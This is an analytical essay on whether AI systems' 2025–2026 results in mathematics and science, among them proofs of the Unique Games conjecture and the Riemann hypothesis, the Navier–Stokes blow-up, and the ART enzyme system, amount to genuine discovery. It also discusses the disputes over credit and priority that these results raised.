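The first widely noticed announcement, in October 2025, was wrong. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from Thomas Bloom's website on Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers. This was useful, because Bloom had not known of those papers, but it only sped up a literature search.

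The results in the table were new. The table leaves out the 2026 results on the equations of fluid flow, where researchers dispute who came first.

| Date in 2026 | What AI solved | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | The unit distance conjecture (OpenAI) | Counterexample |
| 21 May | 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (an agent that writes Lean) | Proofs and disproofs |
| 19 July | The Jacobian conjecture (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude) | Counterexample |
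| 1 August | Ten problems in mathematics and computer science (OpenAI) | Mixed, with counterexamples to the most famous |
| 6 October | 372 problems, some only in part (OpenAI) | 78 counterexamples, the rest mostly general proofs |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | Proof |

In the unit distance conjecture, Erdős proposed that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

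OpenAI's October release was much larger: *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI classes 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of them. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The parts that no computer has checked probably contain mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking program found a nontrivial error in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although the main conclusions survived revision.

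A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that Alpöge announced the proof in four pages and posted a Lean archive of 17 million lines the same day. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib verified the proof.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the AI risk researcher Damon Binder (djbinder, 2026) calls AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. According to a passage of his reproduced in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of 300 leading open problems were solved in 2026, 88 by AI systems working alone or with people and seven by people working without AI.

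Binder uses these counts to estimate how many years of human research the AI results replaced, which is a measure of speed. The counts are still somewhat better evidence of discovery than counts of software flaws. Specialists had tried for decades to solve many of these problems, so the obvious uses of known techniques had probably failed already.

The problems AI fails to solve are informative too. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release, which means it published results on roughly 9% of them. Tao (2026) points out in his October lecture *Math 2.0* that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive computation. Outsiders can't tell how the solved problems differ from the rest without knowing how OpenAI chose the 4,000. Henry Wilton complains about this in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions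 to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first impressions of the release.

### Literature finds, routine proofs and new arguments

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao described a range of AI solutions, which differ in how much they draw on earlier work. As Adamczewski and Bloom summarise it, at one end the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to real research.

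The ten Erdős problems of October 2025 belong at the first end. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved afterwards were routine, and their solutions are new instances. Bloom describes these problems as obscure ones that people had forgotten until his website made them popular, and says the solutions slightly modified well-known techniques.

The agent in the May study seems to have succeeded mainly through repeated attempts. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the agent solved nine problems for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The nine are separate statements from only seven of Erdős's problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count just four of those seven as unambiguously solved.

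Bloom makes an exception for three AI solutions, including the one to the unit distance conjecture. These problems were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. If many specialists tried to solve a problem and published only partial results, the missing step probably wasn't obvious to them, though this doesn't prove that the solution contains new ideas.

In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Roman Sauer gives a good example of a new combination. His favourite trick is to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. OpenAI's model used that trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says could hardly be further apart. He recognised the trick as his own but still called the solutions "deeply creative".

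### An audit of 38 problem families

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's October release to extract their "instruments", Xie's term for the lemmas, constructions and methods that a proof introduces to reach its conclusion. An AI system read each family and usually picked out up to three instruments. It traced each one through the proof, searched the literature for the most similar work and gave the instrument one of four grades.

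| Grade | Meaning | Nearest rung on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| New | No precedent found, though the parts may be classical | New kind, often on a small scale |
| New combination | Known ingredients in an apparently new union or application | New combination |
| Incremental | A refinement of an established technique | New instance |
| Unclear | Too little evidence to decide | |

Xie gives no totals because many families received mixed grades, such as "combination leaning new". But nearly all the overall grades fall between "new" and "combination". Only one family was graded incremental overall, although its title, which refers to universal computation in fluid flows, is among the most ambitious. Its construction starts with a chosen flow and then defines the outside force as whatever makes the equations hold.

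The audit also describes eleven patterns that recur across the proofs. In one of the most common, the model applies an established method in a new setting. For example, it used a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to settle a long-standing question about Thompson's group F, a much-studied object in algebra. It also used a 2009 theorem about circuits in a proof about prime factors. Many experts knew these theorems, but the audit found no record of anyone using them this way.

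A result can be extremely important even when its methods are familiar. OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip where earlier mathematicians had ruled them out only in a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented, but they report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Xie grades the overall design as a combination, leaning toward new.

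Another pattern is rediscovery without citation, where the audit found closely related earlier work that the paper doesn't mention. Sometimes that work does appear in OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning, so someone who read only the paper would give the model too much credit. This error is easy to correct if companies publish the reasoning, but OpenAI published such summaries for only ten of the results.

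Xie found no new theory comparable to motives, which Alexander Grothendieck proposed in the 1960s as a common source for several ways of studying geometric shapes. This is only weak evidence that AI can't produce such a theory, because few mathematicians have produced one and doing so usually takes years. OpenAI asked for solutions to stated problems, and its results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

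The audit probably overstates how original the release is. Xie chose prominent problems, whose solutions are more likely than average to need something new. The literature searches were incomplete, and for some families the AI relied partly on its training, so a known device was graded "new" whenever the AI missed its precedent. Earlier experiments found that AI judges tend to overrate the novelty of AI ideas. Xie calls the grades provisional and did not run the Lean proofs. The number of "new" grades is weak evidence of discovery, because many would appear even if most of the devices had forgotten precedents. A particular device that specialists can examine is better evidence.

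### Two devices from the October proofs

The first device, graded new, comes from OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a network in which every item must be given a label from a fixed list. Each link joins two items, and for any label on the first, exactly one label on the second satisfies the link. The conjecture is that no efficient method can reliably distinguish networks where almost all the links can be satisfied at once from networks where almost none can, unless a whole class of famously hard problems turns out to be easy. The proof, which has a full Lean version, works by translating known hard problems into unique games.

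Such translations rely on a test that adds small random changes, or noise, to an encoded answer. The noise must leave a genuine answer intact nearly every time but expose a fake one, and meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet.

A vote gives a rough idea of how both can happen. If noise flips one randomly chosen vote out of 1,001, the majority result almost never changes. But the flip always changes the parity of the yes votes, which is whether their number is odd or even.

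OpenAI's model built something similar for answers many bits long, which Xie calls a "latent alphabet gadget". It encodes each answer in a larger hidden space, and a decoding rule recovers the answer. The noise rarely changes what the rule recovers, but any sufficiently varied collection of parity checks detects the noise at least one time in eight. Any false answer that survives the noise must therefore have a simple structure, and an existing theorem covers that case. The model kept the simple test and changed the noise, whereas Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose in 2018 but could not combine them.

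Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years, read the paper on the night of its release. In messages included in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the two codes researchers would have expected. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

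This is some of the best public evidence for a discovery on the top rung. Moshkovitz knew the field well enough to recognise a borrowed construction, and she had no stake in OpenAI's success. Xie reached the same verdict in an audit. The proof is public, so other specialists can look for a precedent. Kettle knew his field similarly well when he judged Shared-Parser Confusion, but he was judging his own system. But Moshkovitz's verdict was a first impression, and a careful search could still find a precedent.

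The second device, graded a combination, helps solve a problem about the relativistic Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe a plasma as a cloud of charged particles interacting through electric and magnetic fields. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth starting state could give some particles unlimited momentum in a finite time, at which point the equations would break down.

Earlier methods estimated the size of the force at every instant. This overstates its effect, because pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. The model instead added up the pushes over a short interval, with their directions, and estimated the net change in momentum. It found that each doubling of the largest momentum takes a minimum time, and that this minimum shrinks slowly:

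total time for n doublings ≥ c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

Here c is a positive constant. Ten doublings take at least 2.9c, and a million take at least 14.4c. This sum has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long, and the momentum stays finite at every finite time. If the minimum time had halved with each doubling, the total could have stayed below 2c and the argument would have failed.

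A 2025 paper by Cheverry and Ibrahim already contained the idea of measuring the change over an interval. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning cites that paper six times, but the finished manuscript doesn't cite it. The argument about doublings and a way of counting changes of direction appear to be the model's own additions, so the result is more than a repetition. An automatic novelty score based only on the proof's ingredients could easily miss both what the model borrowed and what it added.

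### How AI accounts differ from human papers

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers about the same problems. Ding matched each AI account with up to five human texts of similar length, giving 31 pairs. Programs trained on other papers scored how strongly each text emphasised six things. One program was trained to distinguish papers that list open problems from ordinary research papers.

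The differences below are in standard deviations of the human papers on the same problem. A positive number means more emphasis in the AI accounts.

| What the text emphasises | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Uncertainty and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
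| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining the method | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

The second row fits what Xie found, since a model that applies a theorem from one field in another will have connections to report. Some of the other differences arise because most of these problems were still open when people wrote about them, so they had less to say about a solution and more reason to discuss limits and next steps. Complete original AI texts were available for only five of the problems, but a second analysis of those five showed differences in the same directions. Ding presents the results as differences in how people and AI companies report research, and doesn't claim to have measured how either side thinks.

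Formal proofs show a related difference in how much they reuse lemmas. Mathematicians usually prove a useful lemma once and then refer back to it, which is shorter than repeating its argument. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of the possible saving from this reuse a proof achieves. The figure was 73% for Mathlib and 31% for AI-written proofs. Among proofs that don't call automatic tools, the figures were 86% and 55%.

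If an AI system repeatedly invented concepts that organised a subject, its proofs should make good use of shortcuts, so the low figure is weak evidence against that kind of invention. The evidence is weak because Mathlib's editors polish the proofs they accept, while an AI system can stop as soon as its proof passes Lean's check. A fairer comparison would use the first drafts of human proofs.

### Whether AI is best at counterexamples

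A few days after OpenAI announced its ten results, Timothy Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that AI had found counterexamples for nearly all of the most famous problems it had solved. These included counterexamples to the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and the first example of a non-sofic group, which is a group that finite systems can't approximate in a certain way. If AI were good only at counterexamples, that would support Gangloff's view that AI mostly searches for new members of types that people have already defined.

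Gowers points out that it isn't obvious what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Nobody would call his theorem a counterexample, although one could say that he refuted the claim "however far you go, there is a larger odd number that is not such a sum" by finding a point beyond which it fails. This is because the work went into proving something about every large odd number rather than finding that point. Gowers therefore suggests looking at which part of the statement required the interesting work.

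In the much larger sample from the October release, Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, as counterexamples. So small a share would be unlikely if the AI could do little besides find counterexamples, but nobody has published how many of the 4,000 attempted conjectures were false. A list with few false conjectures would produce few counterexamples however good the model was at finding them.

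OpenAI's model proved that if you colour every point of the plane with five colours, two points exactly one unit apart must share a colour. The natural way to show this is to find a finite pattern of points that needs six colours. Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours this way in 2018, with a pattern of 1,581 points. The model used a general argument instead of finding a pattern. It showed that if any five-colouring avoided such a pair, a well-behaved one would too, and then that no well-behaved one can.

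Even some of the counterexamples came from proofs rather than from searching through candidates. The model refuted Irving Kaplansky's conjecture that in certain algebraic systems the product of two nonzero elements is never zero. The refutation relies on a random network with at least roughly e³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ points, a number with about 130,000 digits. Such a network is too large to write down, so the model had to prove that a suitable one exists.

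The Unique Games proof is harder to classify. It establishes a general theorem, but most of its novelty is in a constructed object, the gadget, whose properties the model had to specify as well as achieve. Under Gowers's approach, one could reasonably emphasise either part. The Riemann hypothesis is easier to classify because the proof shows that every non-trivial zero lies on one line.

Gowers noticed that AI mostly found counterexamples, which was true in August but no longer true within two months. One possible reason for the early pattern is that people can check an explicit counterexample quickly, so such results would be the first that companies could announce with confidence.

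### Who contributed what to the Riemann proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a letter in which Alpöge described the work. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He writes that he guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

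He gives one example of what Claude added. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's proof builds a function that vanishes many times over at each of many points. A function of limited complexity can do this at only a limited number of points, which gives the required bound. The method depends on differentiation, and nobody knew how to differentiate a whole number.

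The new proof imitates the repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for a count up to one million. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

On this account, Alpöge chose the strategy, and Claude supplied at least one decisive idea and most of the later work. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's, which makes it at least a new combination. The device that replaces differentiation might rank higher, but specialists will need time to extract the main ideas from 17 million lines of Lean.

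Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits when Claude gets credit. But he also gave up credit that most mathematicians would badly want, for the most famous open problem in their field. These incentives conflict, and his account is plausible, but only the full record of his exchanges with Claude could show how much he steered it between the ideas he mentions.

Although the Riemann hypothesis is more famous, the Unique Games proof is clearer evidence of what AI can do without an expert's guidance. Xie reports that OpenAI's model pursued the proof as an intermediate goal while working on a different question, about the limits of a standard method for finding approximate solutions. Nobody had suggested the right analogy to the model, and apparently nobody had asked it to prove this theorem in that run.

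### Reuse of AI's new devices

Gangloff's test is whether a new category of object proposed by AI later proves valuable, and one sign of value is that others reuse it. A device that solves unrelated problems is more likely to express a general idea than one that works only for the problem it came from, which may be ingenious engineering. Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in the October papers once they understand them.

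According to Quanta Magazine, researchers applied techniques related to the unit distance proof to other important problems within days, and people substantially improved the original result within weeks. One October paper about networks of AND and OR gates used a lemma to show that a certain task requires very large networks if they have only three layers. Xie combined that lemma with older methods to get a similar result for any fixed number of layers, with the proof to follow in a separate paper. Xie's result is encouraging, but Xie was looking for devices to reuse, which is different from a specialist working on a problem and finding that it needs one.

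The Riemann proof may be the most striking case. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz describes it, starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result involving a determinant related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. If the first result supplied an essential idea, then an AI-generated idea helped solve the best-known problem in mathematics within 41 days of OpenAI's announcement.

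Four other papers in the October release cite the theorem about the strip without zeros. These citations show that the result is important, but not that the method behind it is original, because a paper can rely on a theorem without using any idea from its proof. To establish originality, someone has to use the method itself, and a prior-art audit has to find that nobody had it before.

A lack of reuse would also be hard to interpret. Henry Cohn argues in his guest post *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that answers can't be separated from understanding, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to know. A badly explained technique may go unused for years even if it is original. The Unique Games paper, with its nearly unreadable text and irrelevant citations, shows how this could happen.

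Reuse takes time to appear, but much less than it used to. The index of disruptiveness needs years of citations, while reuse in these cases appeared within a few days to a few weeks. This is partly because AI systems can now read a 200-page manuscript and immediately try its methods on other problems. That also makes reuse easier, so a single case is weaker evidence of a new kind of idea than it used to be. The evidence would be much stronger if several independent groups chose a method over older ones for problems that its first proof didn't address.

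## Scientific discoveries and disputes over who came first

Once Lean has verified a proof, mathematicians can immediately check whether its idea is new. Biologists and chemists have to wait for experiments first, and even a thorough prior-art audit can't find results that other laboratories haven't published. Unpublished work can also cause problems in mathematics, as the dispute over fluid flow showed in September 2026.

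### GNoME's crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced in *Nature* that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. About 381,000 of them should be stable, meaning that no mixture of other known substances with the same atoms would have lower energy. GNoME produced many candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, and a slower physical calculation checked the promising ones.

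DeepMind pointed out that other laboratories had made 736 of GNoME's predicted structures without its help. This was good evidence that the predictions were sound, but it also made those structures poor examples of AI discovery.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were slight variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. The two chemists expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds but had not yet found one.

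The calculations can also make a known material look new, because they give every atom a fixed place in a repeating pattern. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random. A compound predicted to be ordered may therefore turn out, when made, to be a known disordered one. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues found this problem in the output of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley whose developers had reported making 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days. Palgrave and Schoop's group concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

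DeepMind stood by its paper, and other researchers now train their own models on the published structures. In December 2025 the company announced an automated materials laboratory in Britain, planned for 2026. The crystals on GNoME's list need more testing, but a successful test of one made by swapping elements would usually confirm only a new instance of a known kind.

### The AI co-scientist and the phage tails

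Google's AI co-scientist is a set of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In February 2025, José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London described giving it a question that their laboratory had already answered in unpublished work.

The question concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria in virus-like particles. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to the host. Most phages can infect only a few kinds of bacteria, but the same cf-PICIs occur in many species. The laboratory had found that a cf-PICI builds its own head and joins it to tails from different phages, which lets it enter different hosts. After two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first among five.

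The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* says the system proposed the hypothesis "entirely on its own". The experiments were unpublished, but the same laboratory had already reported in the title of a 2023 paper that these elements steal phage tails. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces were in print, though in different places.

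That makes the hypothesis a modest new combination. The scientists also gave the system a large hint by asking a question they knew had a good answer. The experimental work and a comparison with the AI's hypotheses both appeared in *Cell* in September 2025. That December, Google DeepMind offered the co-scientist to researchers at all 17 US national laboratories.

### Proposals that experiments confirmed

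In the Imperial case the experiments came before the AI's proposal, but Gary Peltz of Stanford University ran his afterwards. He asked the co-scientist for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It proposed three types of drug that change how cells read their genes, and Peltz chose two other candidates himself. His team tested all five on small clusters of human liver cells. According to the results, published in 2025, two of the AI's three choices reduced scarring and neither of Peltz's did.

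This confirms that two of the proposals work in liver cells, though not yet in patients. It is little evidence of whether AI chooses better than an expert, because if two drugs out of five work, both will be among the AI's three by chance 30% of the time. The idea was also not very new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that scientists already knew that all the drugs the co-scientist proposed acted against fibrosis.

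A larger trial in 2026 tested designs instead of hypotheses. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed binders for 15 targets. A binder is a small protein that latches tightly on to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do. Two of the targets came from recent competitions, so that Claude could not draw on recorded successes. Claude also had to check that every design was original. In one version of the trial, the models had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of chip time, enough to run about 260 chips the whole time.

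Two outside firms made and tested the proteins. More than 20% of the designs bound their targets, compared with the usual 10 to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Claude chose where on each target to bind, but it used existing open-source programs to design the proteins and predict their shapes. The working binders are new molecules made with known techniques, so they belong on the second rung. They are still much better evidence than an untested list of candidates, because outside firms measured the binding.

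### The enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats

CRISPR is a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. They first noticed it as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found an enzyme system with similar repeats "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

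The search began with a prompt for Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. By Zhang's account, they narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 worth a closer look. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual phage enzyme, one agent found evenly spaced repeats. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the case to people for review.

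Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (RT) that earlier studies had identified, a partner gene, and a long array of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. When human scientists infected Staphylococcus bacteria with a phage that carries ART, the array produced a set of distinct short RNA molecules. Nobody knows what these molecules do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report's admission that the researchers "have not shown that the RT is active". Nobody has shown that ART edits genes, either.

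Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, make a reasonable case that the search was unusual. Ordinary programs sort DNA by features chosen in advance, so they miss other oddities. Claude noticed the repeats without being told to look for them. But Yoon and colleagues also explain that human experts routinely inspect sequences this way at the end of a large survey, though they can't keep up with the data. On that account, Claude applied a known technique to far more DNA than experts have time to read.

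Some biologists thought "discovery" was the wrong word at this stage. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Lucas Harrington wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. If ART turns out to work by an unknown mechanism, it will be a new kind of biological object. Claude could still be the one to explain that mechanism, and whoever does will deserve much of the credit.

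Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had seen the same thing earlier. He had found the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," he told The New York Times, according to Bot Mutiny. The team had not published this work, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account.

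His emphasis changed somewhat. He told The New York Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. By 8 October, when he told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding", he was not alleging deliberate copying and said he could not demonstrate it. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had supplied much more knowledge and direction than Anthropic's description implied.

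Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biologists had no access to those transcripts. The company did not answer CNN's request for comment. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", which suggests that specialists knew of at least the enzymes, though perhaps not the repeats.

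Anthropic's accounts differ on how much of the work people did. According to its announcement, people contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The announcement and the report are consistent if the announcement refers only to the search, but someone who read only the announcement would not know about the second phase. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out to CNN that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

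Both sides could be right. If Mestre's team saw the repeats first and Claude never had access to their notes, Claude's find was still independent and new in Boden's personal sense. If the notes did reach the model, its answer may have come partly from them. The difference matters greatly for credit and for whether scientists can trust an AI company with unpublished work. It matters less for whether AI produces new ideas, because either way ART is so far at most a new instance.

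### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Solving A or B requires a proof that the flow stays smooth. Solving C or D requires a proof that a flow can blow up, and an outside force may push the fluid if that force is also smooth.

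OpenAI's proof settles statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had earlier proved a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They worked together privately, with help from several AI models. The dates for their work come from Live Science and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and those for OpenAI's work come from its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

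| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain the Euler result | |
| 22 August | Have a Lean-verified proof | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours that two Millennium problems have been solved and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | | Obtains the Navier–Stokes proof, 88 hours after the first agents started |
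| 6 September | | Finishes the Lean check and offers a joint announcement |
| 7 September | Announce the Euler result just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces the Navier–Stokes result |

Both groups built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that blows up. The force for each layer was smooth, but the combined force was rough. A simpler example of this is the sum of the waves cos(4ⁿx)/2ⁿ. Each wave is smooth, and the waves get smaller as n grows, but their steepest slopes are 2ⁿ, which grow without limit. The sum is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Both groups using AI appear to have managed the missing step of keeping the force smooth.

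Buckmaster suspected the similarity was not a coincidence. "When I heard 'forced'," he wrote in a public statement, "it was a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else trying that route. He and Alpöge had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Awan (2026) recounts in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that Buckmaster asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions or could see them. Someone at OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data, but he says he got no immediate answer about training. He made no accusation, and wrote that he did not know what the model had done or whether it had used his data.

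OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort and that it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It initially said it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said, in an update quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system. That period would cover the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project, which had lasted about a year.

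The word "forced" is weaker evidence of copying than Buckmaster suggests. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which permit a force. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Nearly 100 of the agents had already proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force, which is a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI says the two groups' proofs "differ significantly", and specialists can check this because the proofs are public.

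The rumour may have been valuable even if it contained no mathematics, because it suggested that problems of this kind were within reach and so worth a great deal of computing. OpenAI eventually used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes and told reporters the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Besides submitting the problem, OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes after the success with Euler, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful findings between groups. The agents still had to find the proof. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If their papers supplied the cascade and the agents supplied the way to smooth the force,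 the proof is at least a new combination. How much higher it ranks depends on how original the smoothing is.

Scientific American noted that many experts think of the problem as having no outside force. OpenAI's proof therefore settles the official problem but not the version those experts have in mind.

### Why simultaneous discovery settles little

People often make the same discovery independently. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. Usually the necessary pieces had become available to everyone at about the same time. Independent discovery can happen with deep ideas, such as Darwin's and Wallace's theory of natural selection, as well as small improvements.

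A match between an AI result and unpublished human work is weak evidence about whether AI makes discoveries or only speeds up known work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of AI results would match such work if AI makes discoveries, and 15% would if it is only faster, because more people work on routine next steps. Someone who was 20% confident that AI makes discoveries would then drop to 14% after a match and rise to 21% if there was none.

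Even these small changes depend on the cases being a fair sample, which they are not. If each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release had a 2% chance of somebody else being about to publish the same answer, we would expect about seven such matches, and journalists would write about those and ignore the rest.

Some matches are stronger evidence of copying than others. The repeats in ART are a fact about phage DNA, so anyone who examined that stretch carefully would report them. An unusual name, an unnecessary step or an error that appears in both a private draft and an AI's output would be much stronger evidence than a shared result, just as a teacher would be more suspicious of two pupils who made the same strange mistake than of two who gave the same correct answer.

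### Checks on a claim of discovery

A dated record of prompts would have resolved many questions in both disputes. It has to include later prompts and failed attempts, because the first prompt alone can make the work look more independent than it was. In the Navier–Stokes case, the successful group received follow-up prompts based on other agents' findings. The company should also state when the model's training data ended and which user data, if any, went into it. Researchers who compete with AI need dated records too. Mestre's conversations with Claude may help him if the account preserves their dates.

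The prior-art audit should consult a few specialists as well as the literature. Shipman's remark suggests that a confidential call to people who study these enzymes might have turned up the Copenhagen work before the announcement. The caller risks revealing to competitors what to look for, but a neutral third party could compare sealed drafts from both sides. A company can also search its own training data for phrases that only the other group used. For example, "Jumbotron," the name of a stadium screen, should rarely appear near "reverse transcriptase" unless the data include Mestre's notes or somebody else's account of them.

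Companies should also say what people supplied at each stage: the question, the background papers, the choice between candidates, the decision to spend more, and the interpretation. The word "autonomous" is too vague to convey this. Anthropic's technical report was better than its announcement on this point because it separated the search from the analysis that people directed.

Finally, the result needs independent confirmation. Lean does most of this for a theorem. For ART, another laboratory would need to find the repeats, reproduce the short RNAs and, most importantly, establish what they do. If Mestre's team publishes dated data and neither side saw the other's work, their priority claim would also be the first independent confirmation that Claude's finding was real.

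## How forecasts about cybersecurity, mathematics and science turned out

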